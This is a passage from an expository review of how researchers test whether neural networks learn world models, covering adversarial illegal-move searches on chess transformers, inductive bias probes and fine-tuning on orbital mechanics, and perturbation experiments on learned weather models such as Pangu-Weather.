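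A model may be unsound however many legal games it has played. Balogh and Jelasity therefore built adversaries that search for illegal moves, since one is enough to disprove soundness. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods, and had each model play black. The adversary played white, always made legal moves, and won if the model broke the rules.

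Each adversary chooses white's moves differently. The strongest, the illegal move oracle, tries every legal white move and checks the probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply. If that probability is 0.05 after one move and 0.40 after another, the oracle plays the second.

The table gives results for a model trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, which is half of a typical move. On new random games, 99.86% of this model's moves were legal. Each adversary played 1,000 games, each starting with ten moves from the training data.

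| How white chooses among legal moves | Share of games in which the model broke the rules |
|---|---|
| The move the model considers likeliest | 0.172 |
| The move the model considers least likely | 0.516 |
| The move after which a board probe has the largest error | 0.541 |
| At random | 0.673 |
| The illegal move oracle | 0.972 |

None of the 24 models was sound. An adversary that chose the least likely move, the same rule used for the harshest taxi detours, did worse here than random play. A model that passes this test could still fail badly against a better adversary.

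The model could also break the rules by declaring the game over too early. In a breakdown by Balogh and Jelasity, the oracle won 0.445 of games through illegal moves and 0.502 through false endings, which add up to 0.947 rather than the total of 0.972. For random play, the two add up to only 0.257, against a total of 0.673.

Many of the models break down abruptly at 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, so the missing games probably ran past that point. This type of transformer learns a separate code for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the codes for later places. Those failures are poor evidence of whether a model learned the rules of chess, so the figure of 0.673 probably overstates how often random play exposed a wrong rule.

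The oracle's result is less affected, but it is also easy to misread. Suppose a model followed the rules except for random errors in 0.14% of positions. If white had 25 legal moves on each of 40 turns, the oracle could inspect 1,000 positions, and at least one would contain an error in about 75% of games. The oracle's success rate of 0.972 disproves soundness, but the same search would also often succeed against a model with only scattered errors.

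There is better evidence that the errors are systematic. When models trained on random games moved a piece illegally, it was overwhelmingly the king, whose legal moves depend on where every enemy piece can attack. Another model, trained on 16 million human games, lost to the oracle in just under 39% of games, but this rose to 67%, 79% and 86% after openings of 20, 40 and 60 random legal moves. The rules are the same after a random opening, so the model must have relied partly on the kinds of position that people usually reach.

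### Whether the board probe explains the illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether their models chose moves using the board that a probe could read from the last layer. If they did, misleading the probe should have been a good way to cause illegal moves. An adversary built to mislead the probe made it less accurate, but won less often than random play.

They also trained the network and probe together, so that the network had to make the board easy for the probe to read. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the share of squares the probe classified correctly rose from 95.5% to 100.0% after rounding. The oracle's success rate at pushing the network into breaking the rules barely changed, from 0.972 to 0.976, even though the network's last layer now contained an almost perfect board.

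Another check compared the direction in which a small change to the last-layer activations would most affect the probe's error with the direction in which it would most affect next-token prediction error. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine distance of 0.989, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Two random directions among 768 activations would also be almost perpendicular, so the result shows that the two tasks have little in common at that layer.

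Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states have a limited causal connection to the models' predictions. The evidence supports this well for the last layer, but the network has done most of its computation by then. It could compute a move from a board represented in the middle layers and leave an unused copy in the last layer. None of these checks involved editing the board representation and observing the next move, as the Othello experiments did across several layers. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that Othello-GPT uses its board, but they show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal play.

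### Could the tests have failed to bring out the knowledge?

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues against inferring too much from poor test performance, because a model may have a capability that a particular test doesn't bring out. It argues that anyone who claims a model lacks a robust world model should either examine the model's internals or explain why the behavioural test fully brought out what the model can do.

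This objection applies strongly to another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who gave eight language models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats, but scored only 0.21 on compression when the researchers asked whether further statements were consistent with partial clues. Although the models could reason step by step before answering, a different prompt might still have produced more consistent answers. The low score is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-4 could represent.

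It is much weaker against the chess results. Balogh and Jelasity trained those models only on legal games and tested them on the same task in the same notation, so there were no instructions to misunderstand. When the model sampled each token from its four most likely options instead of always taking the top one, the oracle still won 95.8% of games. When they repeated the experiment with LLaMA, a different transformer design, the oracle won 97.9%.

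The objection still limits what a researcher can conclude from such a failure. The jointly trained chess networks did contain the right board, and TaxiGPT usually contained the right intersection, so it would be wrong to say that these models had no representation of the state. But a correct board is not part of a network's mechanism if the network doesn't use it. Even when white chose moves to mislead the probe, only 14% of the illegal moves by the model trained on 10 million random games were legal on the board decoded by the probe. A program that applied the rules of chess to that imperfect board would have rejected the other 86%.

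## Fine-tuning on quantities that the mechanism implies

The taxi and chess tests judge a network on the task it learned in training, but a correct mechanism should also help with other tasks. Kepler's laws predict a planet's future position but not the sun's pull on it. Newton's laws predict both, as well as the path of a cannonball. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, who led the taxi study, says that the two models worked about equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new ones.

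Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new and usually smaller dataset. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use it to test the mechanism. They train a network on a few values of a new quantity that depends only on the proposed state, then look at how the network predicts the remaining values.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as an ordinary probe does. A few examples leave many functions possible, so the network's inductive bias decides what it predicts for other inputs. If the network has learned the proposed state, it should favour functions of that state. When there is a limited number of states, the test works as follows:

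1. Assign 0 or 1 to each state at random.
2. Label 100 inputs, such as sequences of moves, according to the states they lead to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record its predictions for a fixed set of other inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 random datasets, starting from the original network each time.
5. Check whether inputs that lead to the same state get the same predictions.

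No single prediction has to be right, since the labelled examples may not cover every state. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m(x) be the network's prediction after fine-tuning. The two scores are probabilities over random datasets and random pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = P( m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states.

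In the four-room corridor from the previous section, the moves R and RRL both lead to room 2, while RR and RRRL both lead to room 3. The random labels for rooms 2 and 3 can be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. A learner that extrapolates by room always gives the same answer for R and RRL, and the same answer for RR and RRRL, so its R-IB is 1. Its answers for the two rooms differ in two of the four cases, so even this perfect learner has a D-IB of only 0.5.

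Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores. The caption of their main table gives 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. A sentence in their appendix has this the wrong way round, but it also describes larger values as better, which agrees with the caption. They print no formula for the rescaling. Taking 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB would fit the caption, and gives these results for the four inputs:

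| What the learner extrapolates by | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The set of legal next moves | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The latest move | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Rooms 2 and 3 permit the same next moves, so a learner that groups inputs by legal moves gives all four the same answer. In the bottom row, random guessing gets a perfect D-IB score, so a high D-IB is meaningful only if R-IB is also high.

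### Teaching a network about force

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

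The proposed state consists of the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses. These are continuous, so the researchers replaced the random 0s and 1s with random linear functions of the state. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer and measured how much each copy's predictions differed between pairs of inputs. They compared these differences with those of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

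They also fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In one version, the transformer was fine-tuned on the true force vectors at 1% of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly, but an oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

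In another version, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on force strengths from about 10,000 simulated systems. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran this search on five samples, which they call galaxies. One formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

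Vafa and colleagues interpret this as the transformer building a different law for each galaxy. But the five galaxies are random sets of 1,000 points from the same fine-tuned network. A fixed network computes a single function, so the disagreement among the formulas more likely means that none of them describes that function well. The experiment is better evidence that the network had no simple force law, which is still a failure, than that it had five different ones.

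The oracle also had an advantage that the paper doesn't discuss, because it received the planet's mass. The planets' masses differ by a factor of up to 10,000, but the transformer could not work them out from positions. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another, so a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path. The transformer did see two labelled forces from each test system, but to use them it would have had to memorise a separate mass for each of 1,000 systems.

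Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers scaled the forces in our solar system so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, but the transformer still did poorly. They also pretrained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion around their common centre should reveal the masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

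A small trial with three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, is much weaker evidence. Each model received a planet's path with 10 of 450 force strengths filled in and had to supply the rest. Most results were poor, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and all three models date from 2025.

### Corridors and Othello boards

The researchers ran the version with 0s and 1s on Othello and on corridors of two to five positions, which they call lattices. They pretrained five kinds of network to predict the next move and compared each with a copy that received the same fine-tuning but no pretraining. The networks scored well on the shortest corridors and worse as the corridors grew. The table shows rescaled scores for three kinds, including Mamba, a newer design that, like an LSTM, carries a memory from step to step.

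| Network | Five positions: R-IB | Five positions: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

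These low scores don't come from poor play. The paper's table gives the share of legal Othello moves as between 99.2% and 99.9% for the five networks, although its text gives about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. In the five-position corridor, every network's top prediction was always legal.

The Othello result seems to conflict with the editing experiments, in which changing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves. D-IB is a poor guide here because a network that fits a smooth function to a perfect internal board will usually give the same answer for two boards that differ by a single disc, while the random labels treat those boards as unrelated. The R-IB result is harder to dismiss, because two move orders that reach the same position produce exactly the same board. If the rescaling above is right, an R-IB of 0.70 means that the transformer gave such pairs the same answer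 about 85% of the time, and that something besides the board affected the prediction in the other 15%.

A network can use its internal representation of the board to choose moves without relying on that representation alone for a new task. Its activations also contain information about the order of the moves, and when fine-tuned on 100 examples, the network may learn to use either.

Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other networks also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still gave a board with exactly the right legal moves.

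The corridor shows why the gap in D-IB doesn't establish that a network groups positions by their legal moves. The middle three of the five positions permit the same moves, but they are also close together. Two of them are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs that permit different moves. A network that represents position imprecisely would confuse neighbours more often and show the same gap. Comparing only pairs that are equally far apart would separate the two explanations. The reconstructed boards are better evidence, because a random error would often change the legal moves.

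### Whether the scores predict success on new tasks

To see whether the scores matter in practice, the researchers fine-tuned the Othello networks on three questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. On that question, the pretrained transformer was correct 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that was not pretrained. Pretraining helped all five kinds of network on all three questions, so they must have learned something useful about the board from it.

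Vafa and colleagues also conclude that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on these questions. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report the size of its correlation with performance, but not the sign. Recomputing the correlations from their tables for all ten networks reproduces the published sizes, but the correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Networks with higher combined scores therefore tended to perform worse, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

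An untrained recurrent network contributes most to the negative correlations. Its R-IB of 0.23 and D-IB of 0.99 are close to what coin flipping would give, but because its D-IB is almost 1, dividing by 1 − D-IB gives it by far the highest combined score, 22.8. The correlations stay negative even without this network. The two scores still describe how a network extrapolates, but these data don't show that they predict how well it will learn a new task.

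### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit transformer failed because of how it was built. The model cuts the coordinates into 7,000 bins and gives each bin its own code. These codes start out random, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the released model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the codes had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted with that readout looked like a fuzzy cloud.

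On a simpler task, predicting a sine wave, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

According to this formula, an equally good map with twice as many bins requires about 2.2 times as much data. The improvement slowed with very large datasets, so more data might not have fixed the original model.

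The network may have had a good map even though the one in the codes is poor. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must have located the planets much more precisely than the map in the codes does. The poor map is a plausible reason why distance was hard to learn, but it doesn't show that the network couldn't represent distance.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. When these networks took their own predictions as input, small errors quickly built up, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks much more stable. With the best amount of noise, they predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, at every dataset size Liu and colleagues tried.

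Finally, they varied the context, the number of past positions the network can see. They used linear probes to look for the force and for variables that describe the ellipse, namely its long and short axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

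Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. (A caption in their appendix reverses the two, but the text and the other results agree with this naming.) The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out the noise, whereas working out a force from two positions does not. A researcher who chose between the networks by forecast error would therefore pick the Keplerian one, which had not learned the force.

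### What data would penalise an ellipse?

Neither paper discusses whether its training data could favour Newton over Kepler. A planet pulled only by its sun follows an exact ellipse, and Kepler's rules for its timing are also exact. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time, always with the same sun. Vafa and colleagues included several planets but left out their pull on one another, and generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation. In both datasets, a network that continues the ellipse would make no error, so the two mechanisms can't be told apart from these data, just as the two catchment models couldn't be told apart from flow.

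If the training data included a third body, so that the planets attracted one another, a network could not reach zero error by continuing ellipses. When Saturn is closest to Jupiter, for example, Jupiter pulls on it with about 0.5% of the sun's force, so Saturn's path slowly departs from any fixed ellipse. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus had drifted from its predicted path. The network might still learn a set of corrections to the ellipse instead of a law of force.

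A sudden push would be a simpler test of the two existing networks. Suppose a rocket changes a planet's velocity halfway through the record, putting the planet on a new ellipse. A network that computes the force from the last two positions should be right again as soon as both positions come from after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions should make large errors at first and improve as the old positions drop out. The new orbit would have to be within the training range, so that the Newtonian network's input resembles its training data. The Keplerian network's input would be unlike its training data in any case, so large errors alone would be weak evidence that it fits an ellipse. It would be much better evidence if its errors matched those of an ellipse fitted to the mixed positions.

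Kepler's and Newton's variables contain the same information about the state. The ellipse, the planet's place on it and the sun's mass can be calculated from the planet's position, its velocity and the sun's mass, and vice versa. But a linear function of position and velocity is a complicated function of the ellipse's shape, so a Keplerian network could extrapolate badly from a few examples in the inductive bias probe even if it has all the information about the state. Fine-tuning on the ellipse's long axis as well as on the force would help distinguish a network that uses Kepler's variables from one that uses neither set.

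### How much the force probe proves

The force score of 0.999 looks like strong evidence for a Newtonian mechanism, but force is closely related to the positions on which the network trained. If the planet's mass is 1, its acceleration equals the force on it, and for a short time step Δt,

force ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

The network takes the current and previous positions as inputs and outputs the next position. If it predicts accurately and keeps its inputs available, a linear probe could approximate the force by adding and subtracting these positions, whatever mechanism produced the prediction. Liu and colleagues don't consider this possibility. One can calculate how accurate the approximation is from their time step, which was 0.2 in units where a planet at distance 1 takes about 6.3 to complete an orbit.

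| Orbit | True force | Force calculated from three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Circle of radius 1 | 1.00 | 0.997 |
| Circle of radius 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| Most elongated small orbit, at its closest to the sun | 100 | 19 |

On the wide, round orbits, a good force score is almost guaranteed, so it is little evidence of anything beyond good predictions. Adding and subtracting positions gives an inaccurate force when a planet passes close to the sun, because the planet travels too far in one step. R² depends on squared errors, so errors on these rare large forces largely determine the score. If the test included the whole range of orbits, this calculation probably couldn't produce a score of 0.999.

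A probe may also recover the force from a network that hasn't learned it. With a fixed sun, the force depends only on the current position, which is one of the inputs, so a layer with many nonlinear units may let a probe compute 1/r² even if the network is untrained. Liu and colleagues report the best score from any layer but give no score for an untrained network. Their 100-position network is a partial control. It also receives the current position and predicts more accurately than the two-position network, but its force score was only about 0.9, so the two-position network seems to represent the force more directly.

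Finding out whether the network uses the force to predict the next position takes a separate test, in which we edit the force inside the network. If the network does use it, doubling the force at distance 1 should move the next predicted position about 0.04 closer to the sun, because the shift is the extra force times Δt². If the prediction doesn't move, and the old value hasn't reappeared in a later layer, the network probably represents the force without using it for this prediction.

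### Revealing a mechanism or building one

Fine-tuning changes the network under test, so a good result might come from something the network learned during fine-tuning. A poor result might mean that the network never had the mechanism, or that fine-tuning damaged it.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) reports examples of both problems. It repeats the orbit experiment and compares several ways of extracting the force from the pretrained transformer, using 50 sets of orbits from outside the transformer's training range.

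| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning changed the network's later layers most. Among the units that changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning erased physics the network had learned.

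The probe's score of 0.91 is inflated because Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its scores on the same 50 test sets. The best formula they found for the probe's output only partly matched Newton's law. It contained 0.1/r², but the masses didn't multiply this term, and the formula also needed an extra sine term. The damage may also depend on the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. A network can ignore a variable that never changes without becoming less accurate on that data, so fine-tuning on stars of different masses might have done less harm.

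Their simulation of a supernova shows the opposite problem. None of the networks they trained predicted the explosion well, and linear probes on the frozen networks recovered almost nothing about its total internal energy (correlations of about 0.2 at most). After full fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71 and the average error fell from 140% to 18%. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned result would have credited pretraining with knowledge the network gained during fine-tuning.

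Studies of language models mostly find that fine-tuning builds on existing mechanisms. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), the components that a model used to track objects kept the same function after fine-tuning, with extra components helping. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on indirect object identification amplified the existing mechanism, and that training on corrupted data mainly changed components of that mechanism. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes the usual changes as small and localized, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, reaches a similar view.

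These findings may not apply to the transformer trained on orbits, because it had never output a force, whereas the language models already had a way of doing their task. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a pretrained mechanism unchanged, even an undesirable one. But the mechanism had to change in a case where nothing in the pretrained model could transfer to the new data.

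A few extra measurements can show which of these has happened:

- **Before fine-tuning**, train a linear probe for the new quantity on the frozen network. If the probe does well and fine-tuning does badly, as with the orbits, the information was present and the fine-tuning failed to exploit it.
- **Fine-tune an untrained copy** on the same examples. If it does nearly as well, the examples themselves taught the task. Asked which half of the board held more black discs, the untrained Othello transformer was right 85.5% of the time, so a score of 86% from a pretrained one would mean very little.
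- **Vary the number of labelled examples.** A network that already has the right variables should need far fewer than an untrained one.
- **After fine-tuning**, test the network on its original task and read the old variables again. If it can no longer predict orbits, its force predictions reveal little about the mechanism that used to predict them.

Vafa and colleagues compared pretrained models with untrained ones on the corridor and Othello. The pretrained Othello transformer's R-IB was 0.70, no better than an untrained transformer's 0.71, so its score provides no evidence that pretraining gave it a bias towards the board.

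Damage from fine-tuning matters to someone who wants to adapt a network to new tasks, because a mechanism that doesn't survive adaptation is of little use to them. Vafa and colleagues define inductive bias by what the network learns when it adapts, so the orbit transformer failed by their definition. But that failure doesn't show how the original network predicted orbits.

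## Perturbing learned weather models

In a perturbation test, the researcher disturbs the simulated system and checks whether it responds as the real one would. This doesn't change the trained weights, so it avoids a risk of fine-tuning, which can alter the mechanism being tested. Weather models suit this method because meteorologists know how the atmosphere responds to many simple disturbances.

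### Training and scoring a weather model

Huawei's Pangu-Weather is a transformer that receives the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure of the whole atmosphere on a grid and predicts the same quantities a few hours later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Pangu-Weather learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Training adjusted the network N to reduce its average error on data from 1979–2017. It has four separately trained versions, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and its longer forecasts are rollouts.

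Researchers score learned weather models on years after the training period, mostly by the size of the error at each grid point. Another common score is the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average, and a forecast usually counts as skilful while this correlation stays above 0.6. Both scores measure whether the model predicts the right state. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) points out that training rewards any relationship that improves prediction, including a statistical shortcut.

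A forecast of weather that could not happen can get a better error score than a realistic one. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s at one of two places, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one place has a total squared error of 0 when it is right and 800 when it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of a 10 m/s rise at both places always has an error of 200, so it scores better even though it predicts two weak storms, which cannot happen.

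### How the perturbation test works

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, began with the average weather of a season, x̄. This is smoother than the weather on any real day, and Pangu-Weather doesn't predict that it will stay the same. They therefore computed the change that the network predicts in one step and subtracted it at every step:

d = N(x̄) − x̄

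x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − d + f

If the average temperature somewhere is 10 °C and the network predicts 10.4 °C for the next day, d is 0.4 °C there, and subtracting it keeps the temperature at 10 °C. The whole atmosphere stays fixed unless the researcher adds a disturbance, so any change must come from that disturbance. In one experiment, the disturbance was a constant heating f. In the other three, f was zero and the disturbance was in the starting state.

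Hakim and Masanam expected the model to fail. In the real atmosphere, waves and winds carry a disturbance outwards at limited speeds, but nothing in the training prevented the network from changing the weather everywhere at once. In all four experiments, the disturbance spread outwards from its source. The network's design may partly explain this, since its attention works within limited windows of the map. Running an untrained copy would have shown how much the design contributed.

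### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

**Steady tropical heating.** Warming the air over part of the tropics should draw in winds along the equator and set up a rotating circulation on each side of it, a pattern known as the Matsuno–Gill response. It should also send large waves towards the poles, mainly in the winter hemisphere, where the winds guide them better. Hakim and Masanam warmed the air around longitude 120° east by 0.1 °C a day, using average northern winter weather. The network produced the circulations and a train of waves in each hemisphere, larger in the north. By day 20, the waves had changed the height at which air pressure equals 500 hPa (normally about 5.5 km) by more than 100 m in places.

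Extratropical cyclones, which are storms that form outside the tropics, draw their energy from the temperature contrast between cold and warm air. A trough of low pressure high in the atmosphere should cause a surface storm to form to its east, and new troughs should appear downstream faster than the original travels. The researchers placed a trough at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. After two days, a surface storm had formed to its east. By day 4, the disturbance had grown into a group of waves that reached western North America, and the storm lay almost directly under the trough, as in a mature cyclone. Repeating the experiment with summer weather produced much weaker storms, as expected.

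This success is the least surprising of the four. The researchers built the trough from the pattern that usually accompanies low pressure at that place in ERA5, so a network that had only learned which weather patterns tend to follow others could also have produced the storm.

**Geostrophic adjustment.** Away from the equator, wind mostly blows along lines of equal pressure, because the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation balances the push towards low pressure. Hakim and Masanam broke this balance by lowering the 500 hPa height by 100 m in one region without changing the wind or temperature. Air should first move towards the low, then turn right (in the northern hemisphere) until it flows around the low.

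| Hours | Deepest part of the low | Added wind in the model | Turn expected from simple theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 m | None | 0° |
| 1 | −89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low | 10° |
| 3 | −74 m | About 10 m/s, inward but turning clockwise | 29° |
| 6 | −58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours | 58° |

This test is harder because ERA5 contains no state in which a deep low has no wind around it. On the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the model's winds headed straight for the centre of the low and turned more slowly, in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

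The timing is less clear. Hakim and Masanam judged the six hours consistent with physics because a Foucault pendulum at this latitude makes a quarter turn in about nine hours. Air that starts from rest under a constant pressure force turns at the same rate, which was used to calculate the last column of the table. After six hours the wind should have turned only 58°, but in the model it had turned almost 90°. The calculation ignores the weakening of the low and the background winds, so the gap doesn't prove an error, but it does show that the timing can be judged "about right" even when the wind has turned about half again as far as calculated.

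A weak low-pressure system over the Atlantic can grow into a hurricane only if it starts out strong enough and the air is moist, because condensing water supplies the heat that drives the storm. The researchers placed lows of different strengths in average late-summer weather. Lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly and followed the usual path north-west. When they removed all the water vapour, a low that had previously grown into a hurricane quickly died out.

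The dry experiment is better evidence than the track because it intervenes on moisture, the variable that matters. But the network was never trained on a completely dry atmosphere, and it might weaken any storm placed in one. Drying out the winter cyclone would be a good control because that storm gets much of its energy from temperature contrasts and should still develop.

Hakim and Masanam judged agreement by comparing maps with published theory and earlier simulations. They called the agreement "qualitative, if not quantitative", and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. Their results are good evidence that Pangu-Weather does more than replay sequences from its training data. Later tests examined things that their maps could not show.

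### Very small errors

Forecasters run many copies of a forecast from slightly different starting states and measure how quickly the copies diverge. If errors always doubled every two days, making the starting errors ten times smaller would delay a given loss of accuracy by 6.6 days, and another tenfold reduction would add another 6.6. In the real atmosphere, each further reduction is thought to gain less time. Tiny errors grow fastest in small, short-lived motions, such as those in thunderstorms, then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

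In 2023, Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect. Its forecasts still diverge, but at a rate that hardly depends on the size of the starting error. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small or fast motions. It tests the idea in a twin experiment with a synthetic atmosphere of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Networks with the same design trained on all the variables, at the simulator's own time step, showed rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

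Pangu-Weather's four versions show a similar trade-off. As the time step shrinks from 24 hours to 1, error growth becomes more like that of a physics-based model, but the period of skilful forecasts falls from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of this loss may instead arise because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add an error at each. The one-hour version also isn't fully physical, because its fastest early error growth doesn't always occur where it is raining, and its forecasts develop more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains.

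Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to predict past weather from present weather. Its predictions remained skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version. Running physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information that a reversed simulation would have to recover. The network had learned a system that is smoother than the real atmosphere and easier to predict in both directions.

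Newer models have not solved the problem. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Selz and Craig found no butterfly effect in GenCast, which generates many possible forecasts, or in NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves physical equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran the ensemble version of NeuralGCM from one date in June 2021. At wavelengths of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the spread in the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, and the spread did not grow enough to match it. GenCast and two other purely learned models began with the full spread at that scale, so it is not evidence of a fault that their spread did not grow further.

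### Energy and balance

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of physical checks and applies them to daily forecasts from 2020. One check finds the longest wavelength at which a forecast has less than half the wind energy in the ERA5 reanalysis. Ideally, this is the shortest wavelength the model's grid can represent. Another compares the predicted wind with the wind that the predicted pressure implies, then subtracts the same mismatch in ERA5, since real weather is never perfectly balanced.

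| Model | Wavelength where energy first falls below half, after 12 hours | Same, after 10 days | Extra wind–pressure mismatch after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 km | 112 km | 0.17 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 505 km | 1.76 m/s |
| GraphCast | 320 km | 1,127 km | 2.08 m/s |
| FuXi | 334 km | 3,128 km | 28.79 m/s |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | 315 km | 315 km | −0.50 m/s |

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast lose fine detail as the forecast goes on, as the example of the two possible storms would suggest. After 10 days, FuXi instead has too little energy at wavelengths of about 3,000 km and too much at the finest scales, where the excess may be artificial noise. NeuralGCM keeps all the detail its coarser grid can hold. Its negative mismatch means its winds are slightly closer to perfect balance than those in ERA5, which is also a departure from real weather, though a small one.

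NeuralGCM also had almost no drift in the total mass of dry air, but this is weak evidence. The researchers calculated the mass from surface pressure, which for NeuralGCM they took from ERA5, so the drift would have been close to zero even if the model had handled mass badly.

Models that generate many forecasts don't have to average them, so they can avoid most of the blurring. Chen and colleagues found realistic amounts of energy at each scale in GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, but none of the three moved energy from small scales to large ones as the atmosphere does. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM did, but had too little energy at intermediate scales. A model can therefore have the right amount of energy at each scale without moving energy between scales correctly.

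Wind and pressure must also balance inside a tropical cyclone, where the curved path of the air matters:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

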